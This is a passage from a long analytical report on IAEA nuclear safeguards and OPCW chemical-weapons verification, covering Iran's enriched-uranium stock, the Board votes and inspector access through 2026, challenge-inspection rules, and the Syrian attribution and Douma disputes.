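- 259.7 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.4 significant quantities

Including the 8 kg that inspectors had not verified raises the result to 10.6 significant quantities. Both figures are upper limits because 60 percent is the highest enrichment in the stock. They are consistent with the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, which describes the stock as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran also had 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 percent, which was almost fourteen times as much uranium but only about four significant quantities.

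The Agency uses the figure of ten significant quantities mainly to decide how often its inspectors need to visit. The figure does not mean that Iran has ten bombs or wants them. The Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By then, its inspectors had not seen the stock for more than six weeks.

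The same thresholds apply to Japan, Brazil and Iran, and they are much older than the current dispute, so no state can reasonably claim that the Agency invented them for its case. They are still conventions, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that a competent designer could make a bomb with far less material. At large plants, measurement error can also exceed the thresholds. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there can't confirm from the accounts alone that nothing is missing, so they have to rely heavily on seals and cameras.

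### Refusing an inspector

The Agency hires its inspectors, but it needs a state's consent to send them there. Under the standard agreement, the Director General gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also withdraw its consent later. The Agency then has to propose someone else, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The Antarctic Treaty gives states no right to refuse an observer.

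Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors. Grossi said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on enrichment. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted this, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry presented the withdrawal as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it accused of using the Board for political purposes.

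So Iran responded to a dispute with four governments by removing inspectors who worked for none of them. The Agency could send replacements, but they would not know Iran's plants as well, and in May 2025 Grossi still listed the loss among the obstacles to his inspectors' work. A state can have legitimate reasons for wanting the right to refuse inspectors, since it may suspect one of being a spy. But it doesn't have to prove the suspicion, and its refusals can do a good deal of damage before they become a matter for the Board.

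### Staff, sites and money

The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two per location, but the Agency doesn't spread them evenly. Before June 2025, its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

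In the early 2020s the Agency had somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors, supported by several hundred analysts, technicians and other safeguards staff, and spent roughly €150 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget. This is very little for a worldwide system, and a single difficult country can take up a noticeable part of it. In September 2025 the Agency put the cost of checking Iran's commitments under its 2015 nuclear deal, and of applying extra inspection rules there, at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million (IAEA 2025). The Agency therefore depends partly on donor governments for its most contentious work, even if they have no say in what the inspectors write.

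Massimo Aparo, the Agency's head of safeguards, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power. Even so, no state that inspects sites in Antarctica comes close to matching the Agency's coverage.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards soon afterwards. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme with undeclared nuclear material. It enriched uranium mainly with huge electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up, and that few people expected to see again.

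Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings the inspectors visited. They had no routine right to enter the neighbouring buildings, because the standard agreement confined them to agreed points in declared plants. The Agency could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not know where to look, and it did not usually use intelligence from governments. Better links with national intelligence services might not have helped much, since those services had also failed to grasp the size of the programme.

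Even the declared fuel was less secure than years of satisfactory inspections suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could find out and the world could react. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, and war interrupted the plan soon afterwards.

The secret programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave the Agency much wider powers in the country. In July the Board found Iraq in non-compliance. The inspectors had checked Iraq's accounts correctly, but Iraq had left the secret programme out of them, which was the auditor's problem that Hooper described. More inspectors with the same rights would probably have missed the programme too.

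### The Additional Protocol

The Board made some changes under the existing agreements. In 1992 it confirmed that the Agency could make special inspections of undeclared sites. It also asked states to describe a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, under a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Before that, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

To go further, the Agency needed a new legal agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose standard text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it has to tell the Agency about uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The state can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty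 by insisting on managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see. The Protocol also makes it harder for a state to delay an inspector's designation, since the state accepts the person if it does not object within three months.

These powers allow the secretariat to draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, including any the state might have hidden. Without the Protocol, it normally confirms the peaceful use only of material the state has declared. According to an EU statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the secretariat reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025. It was still evaluating another 63 that had the Protocol in force. The process is slow because the secretariat needs evidence about a whole country, whereas an ordinary inspection covers only one plant.

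The Protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, and the states with most to hide have the best reason to stay out. Iran signed it in December 2003, applied it until February 2006 without ratifying it, and applied it again under the nuclear deal of 2015. In February 2021, after the United States had abandoned the deal, Iran stopped applying both the Protocol and modified Code 3.1. According to Grossi's June 2026 report, inspectors have since had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. This gap matters even if inspectors know exactly how much uranium Iran has declared, because a state with a secret stock of centrifuges could set them up in a small building.

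### Iran: the vote and the attacks

The dispute that led to the Board's vote in June 2025 concerned Iran's past nuclear work. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites where Iran had declared no nuclear activity, and they spent years asking for an explanation. In a report of 31 May 2025, Grossi assessed that some of these sites had been part of an organised, undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. He could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

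On 12 June the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate over these places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found, under Article 19, that the Agency couldn't verify that no diversion had occurred. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

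Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the Agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), the Iranian government cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, nevertheless agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying that the procedures did not change the two sides' legal obligations. He told the Board, in a statement published by the IAEA (2025), that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones.

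In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany had used a procedure from the 2015 deal, known as snapback, to bring back earlier UN sanctions and the Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that require Iran to stop enriching uranium. These took effect again at the end of September 2025. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) urged the Board to give the Director General a clear mandate to verify compliance with the restored resolutions, and on 20 November the Board did so. The secretariat therefore had to verify compliance with a ban on enrichment that Iran and two permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and China, say no longer exists.

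Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi blamed the Board's resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* points out that Iran had already declared the agreement void. Iran may only have used the vote as an occasion to make this official.

### The closed sites

Without access to the bombed sites, the Agency's staff bought commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. When the Agency asked to visit the tunnels, Iran answered that they had been the target of illegal military attacks. The Agency also asked to examine a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but whose exact location the Agency does not know. Inspectors were due to visit the plant in June 2025 but cancelled because of the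 war.

Grossi gave technical advice at talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the Agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Its inspectors returned on 1 June, but only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, where they spent three days.

A wider return of inspectors briefly seemed likely. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the fighting resumed. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Najafi (2026), accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum within weeks in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. Inspectors entered no Iranian facility during the three months that Grossi's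 September report covered, and on 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

The position had hardly changed by late 2026. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November, Grossi reported that he still could not conclude that there had been no diversion, and suggested "technical and gradual measures" that might let his inspectors return. He believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is at a single site, which would be nearly five significant quantities.

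Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, responded on 29 November that the Agency cannot demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, as summarised in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

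### What the secretariat reported and what the Board voted

The table separates what the secretariat reported from what the Board decided, since news reports often attribute the whole dispute to "the IAEA". The November 2025 count comes from JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. The June 2026 count comes from the resolution itself, also called *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Diplomats gave Reuters the figures for September.

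| Vote | What the secretariat had reported | What the Board decided | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Questions about undeclared material and sites remained open | Iran was in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement | Grossi should report on the uranium stock and the restored UN resolutions | 19, 3, 12 |
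| 10 June 2026 | Inspectors had access only to Bushehr and couldn't say where the enriched uranium was | Iran must provide information and access without delay | 21, 3, 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Inspectors had had no access to any facility | Grossi should report Iran to the Security Council and General Assembly | 23, 3, 8 |

The Board's membership changes only at the General Conference each September, so the same 35 states were on it for the last three votes, though each count adds up to only 34. Over ten months, four of them seem to have moved from abstaining to voting in favour. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolutions of both November 2025 and September 2026. The votes partly follow alliance lines, but the growing majority suggests that Iran was also losing support among states that had not taken sides because it refused access.

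The timing of the referral was a political choice. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, calls reporting non-compliance to the Security Council a "mandatory obligation". It also lists five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board put off the report to give Iran more time. The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, but a state that watched the Board set aside a mandatory step for fifteen months could reasonably conclude that the step depended on more than the evidence. The Security Council is unlikely to do much with the referral, because Russia and China can veto any penalty, a protection Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946.

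### Iran's charge of politicization

Iran accuses both Grossi and the Board of politicization. In September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Grossi had made the Agency a link in a chain leading from technical reports to political justification and then to war, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026). In Mehr News Agency's *Iran urges IAEA not to weaponise technical reports*, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, called Grossi a servant of Washington and the West and asked how he could lead the United Nations independently if his candidacy for Secretary-General succeeded.

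Grossi dismissed the criticism at a press conference in June 2026, calling it a "political reaction" and adding, "My view is in my reports" (Pala, 2026, *IAEA chief dismisses Iran’s criticism of his handling of its nuclear file*). Asked about claims that Iran was developing a nuclear weapon, he said the Agency had never said so.

The reports largely confirm what he said. They describe what inspectors can't verify, without claiming that Iran has moved uranium to a weapons programme, and the June 2026 report acknowledges Iran's cooperation at Bushehr. Grossi told the Board on 13 June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law. Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States by name, but he did not. He depends on the cooperation of all three countries, so he has an obvious motive for caution, but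 a biased official would have a motive too, so his silence doesn't show whether he is biased.

Iran has a stronger case against the Board. The United States bombed Iranian facilities and then, as a Board member, sponsored and voted on resolutions criticizing Iran for not letting inspectors into them. Unlike a national court, the Board has no rule against a party to a dispute helping to judge it. The non-compliance finding of June 2025 also came one day before the Israeli attack, which makes Iran's claim that the events were linked somewhat plausible, although the timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack or that the Board knew it was coming.

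Najafi's legal arguments are more mixed. He told the Board in September 2026 that the attacks had made inspections impossible, and that the law of treaties excuses a state from an obligation it can't perform. This argument is serious for a bombed enrichment plant while a war is going on, but much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left unharmed. Inspectors also worked at Bushehr in June 2026, even though Iran had reported attacks on the site that spring. Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law its president signed in July 2025.

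His other main point was that the Board had no basis for finding non-compliance, because the Agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" in Iran. But the Board's finding of June 2025 concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. A state can break its duty to declare and explain its material without making any of it into a weapon.

The inspectors' independence came into question in November 2026, after the US State Department offered $20 million, and possible relocation, to anyone with information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times, Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt the Agency's inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi wrote to Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Nobody has shown that any inspector took up the offer, but the Agency cannot prove that none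 ever will, and a state that wants to keep inspectors out can now cite this as another reason.

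## The OPCW: routine inspectors and disputed investigations

The OPCW opened in The Hague in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. It divides its work much as the IAEA does. Inspectors from its Technical Secretariat collect the evidence, an Executive Council of 41 member states considers it, and the Conference of the States Parties, where all 193 members have a vote, settles the biggest questions. The treaty goes further than the NPT because no member may keep the weapons, and each must declare any it has and destroy them while inspectors watch.

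This routine work has caused few arguments. Most of the OPCW's troubles come from Syria, where member states asked it to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons in a war, and later to identify who had.

### Stockpiles and factories

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Article IV of the Convention (University of Oslo text) requires "systematic verification" of every place where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants for as long as the plants were running. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Some older weapons still have to be destroyed, mainly in China, where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors had verified the destruction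 of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

Most inspections now take place at civilian chemical plants, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may have the equipment to make weapons. The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries:

| Type of plant | Inspections in 2025 |
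|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, which states may make in small amounts for research and protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients of weapons that also have some industrial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 130 |

Governments declare their chemical plants every year, and inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and isn't making weapons agents. Most declared plants are eligible for inspection, according to guidance from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice, while Schedule 3 plants and "other chemical production facilities" get five days. There are several thousand plants in that last category, so at 130 inspections a year the average one would wait decades to be inspected.

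Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Its members approved only 210 for 2026, with a return to 241 in 2027. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India pressed the Secretariat to keep to the higher number. The OPCW's budget decision (2025) set spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, which is less than a quarter of what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

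By November 2026 even this was in doubt. About €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived. Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who became Director-General in July, asked every division to pause its operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The United States seems to owe most of the missing money. It had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution by October, according to Greg Koblentz, a US weapons expert quoted by Reuters in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That would leave €13.6 million unpaid, about two thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already used up a reserve of €8 million.

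### The seven-year limit

A government can't easily refuse OPCW inspectors at the last minute. *Part II General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the Secretariat to send every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A government has 30 days to object, and any inspector it doesn't reject counts as accepted. It can still object later, but that won't change a team already on its way.

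OPCW member states did not want the Secretariat to offer lifelong careers, and in 2003 they agreed that professional staff should normally serve no more than seven years in total. An advertisement from early 2026, the OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, accordingly offers a fixed-term contract. The limit brings in people with recent experience of industry or military laboratories and gives more countries a turn at the posts. It may also make inspectors less independent, since someone who may need a job from their own government in a few years has a reason not to offend it.

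The main drawback is the loss of expertise. The OPCW employed about 200 inspectors in its early years, when Russia and the United States had huge stockpiles to destroy. It now has fewer, of whom 53 took at least one training course between October 2025 and March 2026. Anyone who joined in time to help remove Syria's declared weapons in 2014 would normally have had to leave by 2021, five years before Syria's hidden bombs began to turn up. New chemists can learn how to take a sample, but they don't have their predecessors' memories of dealing with Syrian officials. The member states know about the problem. In their budget decision, they asked the Secretariat to continue its work on knowledge management, and the Executive Council had the tenure policy on its agenda in July 2025, according to the OPCW (2025).

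### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine inspectors visit sites that governments have declared. For all other sites, the Convention provides for challenge inspections, which the inspected state has no right to refuse. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the main rules in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the timetable in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

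The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the rule it thinks the other state is breaking, give the information behind its suspicion, and specify the site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it is complete.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither of the two states involved can take part. A member that abstains or stays away therefore helps the inspection go ahead. No single state or ordinary alliance could stop an inspection under this rule, whereas in 1959 the Soviet Union wanted each of three nuclear powers to be able to do so.

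The Director-General chooses the team from the OPCW's own inspectors and leaves out nationals of both states. After that the schedule is very detailed:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
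| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that encloses it |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after the team reaches the site | If the two sides still disagree, the state's perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access to the area inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the state agrees to an extension |
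| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

A state that receives the minimum notice and uses every delay has five days between learning which site is under suspicion and having to let inspectors in. Declared plants have to open faster. During the wait, the inspectors can take air and soil samples in a 50-metre-wide strip around the perimeter and search vehicles as they leave, subject to the same limits that apply inside. They can't search people or private cars. A determined state could probably get documents or a few flasks out in that time, but it would struggle to remove a production line or clean every trace of the chemicals from a building.

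Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access, as the IAEA's do under the Additional Protocol. The state can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or admit only one inspector to a room. It can limit the inspectors to a sample of the buildings, which they choose. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the schedules or the products of their decay, so that the test doesn't reveal a company's recipe. In return, the state has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is innocent, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The rules forbid the state to use national security as an excuse for hiding a violation. The inspectors can't enforce this on the spot, and their main remedy is to describe in their report how much the state let them see.

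The accusing state can send an observer, who may be one of its own nationals, at its own expense. The observer can phone the embassy, make recommendations to the team and hear its findings as it works, but sees only what the inspected state allows. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report then records the refusal. The role is a limited version of the Antarctic system's national observers within an international inspection, and the treaty banning all nuclear tests provides for a similar observer.

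The final report goes to all members, and the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty. It must also consider whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection, and if so, it can make that state pay some of the costs.

### Why no state has asked for one

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force, and people disagree about why. Inspectors have therefore used the procedures for such inspections only in exercises.

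Some see this as a success. Article IX encourages members to raise suspicions privately first and gives the accused state ten days to reply, and the threat of an inspection may make the replies more honest. That effect is hard to check because such exchanges are usually confidential. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Syria hid bombs and rockets for more than a decade while other members said openly that its declaration was incomplete.

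Others think a request is too risky for the accuser. It may have to reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence was removed during the five days, the accused state will claim to have been cleared. It may also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories or military bases. The longer states go without making a request, the more attention the first one would attract, which gives a government that wants a quiet answer less reason to make it.

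*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in Syria instead of launching airstrikes. Russia could not have blocked a request in the Executive Council, because that would have taken 31 votes and it had far fewer. An inspection after an attack would have had other drawbacks, since inspectors would have had to work in a war zone and the OPCW already had a special mission for such cases. Hidden stocks were hard to inspect because a request has to name a site, and governments that knew Syria was hiding weapons may not have known where. The IAEA had met the same problem in Iraq.

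### Syria: from what happened to who did it

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and a UN mission confirmed the use of the nerve agent. Syria joined the Convention within weeks to ward off American airstrikes, and by the following summer it had handed over its declared stockpile. But reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical and isn't on the Convention's schedules, but the Convention still bans using it to hurt people.

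Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, responded by setting up a Fact-Finding Mission with Syria's agreement. Its members interviewed witnesses and doctors, collected samples and studied videos, often without being able to reach the site. Their mandate was to establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not to say who, so even when they confirmed an attack, the Syrian government and its opponents could go on blaming each other.

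The UN Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 with the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which all 15 members supported. Over two years it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Most seriously, it found that the government had released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site and had relied on evidence from the government's enemies. Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate, which ended in November 2017. The complaint about access had some merit, but ending the investigation did not improve access.

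The governments that wanted attribution, an official statement of who carried out an attack, then took the matter to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the vote in effect rewrote the Convention. Supporters replied that the Conference must ensure that members comply, and can hardly do so without knowing who broke the rules. The dispute returned whenever the new Investigation and Identification Team needed money. In November 2019 Russia and its allies tried to block the whole OPCW budget because it funded the team, and lost by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019).

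The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places that had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization. It was the first such suspension in the OPCW's history. The penalty was mild for a government that had gassed its own citizens, but Syria's allies could not veto it, whereas in the Security Council Russia had been able to block the investigation itself.

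### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels held and government forces were about to capture. Rescuers found yellow gas cylinders at two apartment buildings, one on a top-floor terrace and the other on a bed beneath a hole in the roof. The International Peace Institute (2017) had noted that the OPCW could send investigators in under 24 hours because it already had the staff and money. But security problems kept the inspectors out of Douma until two weeks after the attack. By then the dead had been buried, and Syrian government and Russian forces controlled the town.

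In its final report, in March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It found no trace of nerve agents and did not say who was responsible. But only the government side had aircraft, so the claim that the cylinders had fallen from the air implicated the government.

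Internal documents leaked in 2019 set out the objections of two OPCW inspectors. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped, because the damage to the cylinders and the roofs did not fit a fall. The other inspector, a chemist who had worked on an early draft, thought his superiors had exaggerated the chemical evidence. He said the team had found only tiny amounts of chlorine compounds, which could have come from something as ordinary as household bleach. He also wanted the report to include the opinion of toxicologists who had told the team that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. If the two men were right, rebels could have staged the scene.

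Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü, stood by the report and ordered an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry concluded in February 2020 that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson had helped the Fact-Finding Mission but never belonged to it, which Henderson disputes. Arias also said that the chemist had left the OPCW before the team did most of its analysis. During that later work, the mission consulted engineers in three countries, who all found the damage consistent with a fall. Henderson repeated his case to members of the Security Council. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, also sided with the dissenters. Russia tried to have him address the Council in October 2020, but most members did not support the idea.

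The inquiry dealt with the inspectors' conduct, and breaking a confidentiality rule does not make an inspector wrong about chemistry. The Investigation and Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023. It examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements, commissioned new engineering studies and considered whether someone could have staged the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that the gas had killed 43 people whom it could name.

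That report came from the same secretariat, so it was unlikely to satisfy people who distrusted the first one. Still, it addressed the dissenters' main technical arguments, and nobody who claims the attack was staged has convincingly explained how the 43 people died. After the Syrian government fell, medics from Douma told journalists that officials had pressured them into denying the attack. The evidence therefore strongly favours the OPCW's conclusion, but the organisation handled the disagreement much less well. The Soviet draft treaty of 1958 would have let inspectors record their dissent in the report itself. Including such a note, with a reply, might have harmed the OPCW less than the leaks did.

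### What turned up after Assad

The Secretariat had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. It estimated that at least 360 tons of mustard gas and five tons of sarin ingredients had gone missing during the 2013–14 destruction campaign, according to Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up*. Russia still insisted at the end of 2023 that Syria had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

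Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to return. Between March 2025 and March 2026 they visited 20 of more than 100 places that might have been part of the old chemical weapons programme. They interviewed people who had worked in it and found signs of nerve agents at one location. The government also gave them tens of thousands of documents.

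Even a cooperative host could lose the evidence. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Going there was too dangerous, so the Secretariat postponed the visit and advised the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors found possible cylinder parts there. Syria promised to investigate, and Arias circulated the details to all members, as the Council's 2013 decision required.

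The OPCW team had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the regional war, but it was back by May. That month it found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, according to the AP (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reported. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, and said it had detained 18 people with alleged links to the programme. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen Syria destroy since 2014, RTHK (2026) reported. In early November they identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

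In March 2026 the Secretariat still listed 19 of its 26 original questions about Syria's declaration as unresolved. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Dallafior's pause in December 2026 also applied to deployments in Syria.

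The finds largely vindicate the inspectors' judgment. The inspectors had worked out from samples, interviews and inconsistent paperwork that Assad's government was lying, and they said so for a decade while Russia denied it. But they found the weapons only after a revolution replaced the people hiding them.

The new authorities also gave the attribution team access to Syrian territory and original documents for its fifth report, published in January 2026. The team again blamed a government helicopter, this time for an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016 that injured 35 people. The authorities' evidence needs some caution, since they had fought Assad and have their own reasons to see him condemned, but the team had started work on the case nine months before he fell.

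### Attribution stops at Syria's border

The 2018 decision gave the Secretariat a standing power to name perpetrators only in Syria. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that member states would have to decide, case by case, whether to set up a similar system for any other country. He also said he had no authority to act on his own initiative over the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. That position seems slightly inconsistent with Üzümcü's creation of the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, but Üzümcü had Syria's consent.

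The OPCW has made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine at the government's request. Samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The visits did not establish who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said the Secretariat had confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its standards, and asked members to let the OPCW identify those responsible.

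Russia had asked in July 2025 for a visit of its own, and eight months later the Secretariat was still discussing "legal and technical aspects" of the request. There may be good reasons for the delay, but Russia can use it to claim unequal treatment.

Governments have meanwhile gone back to investigating for themselves. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national investigations had found epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise, in samples from the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Arias confirmed that killing someone with it would count as using a chemical weapon, but he left the rest to the Council. The same conclusion from five governments is better evidence than a conclusion from one, but all five are opponents of Russia, and a sceptical third state still has no OPCW finding to rely on.

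### The removal of José Bustani

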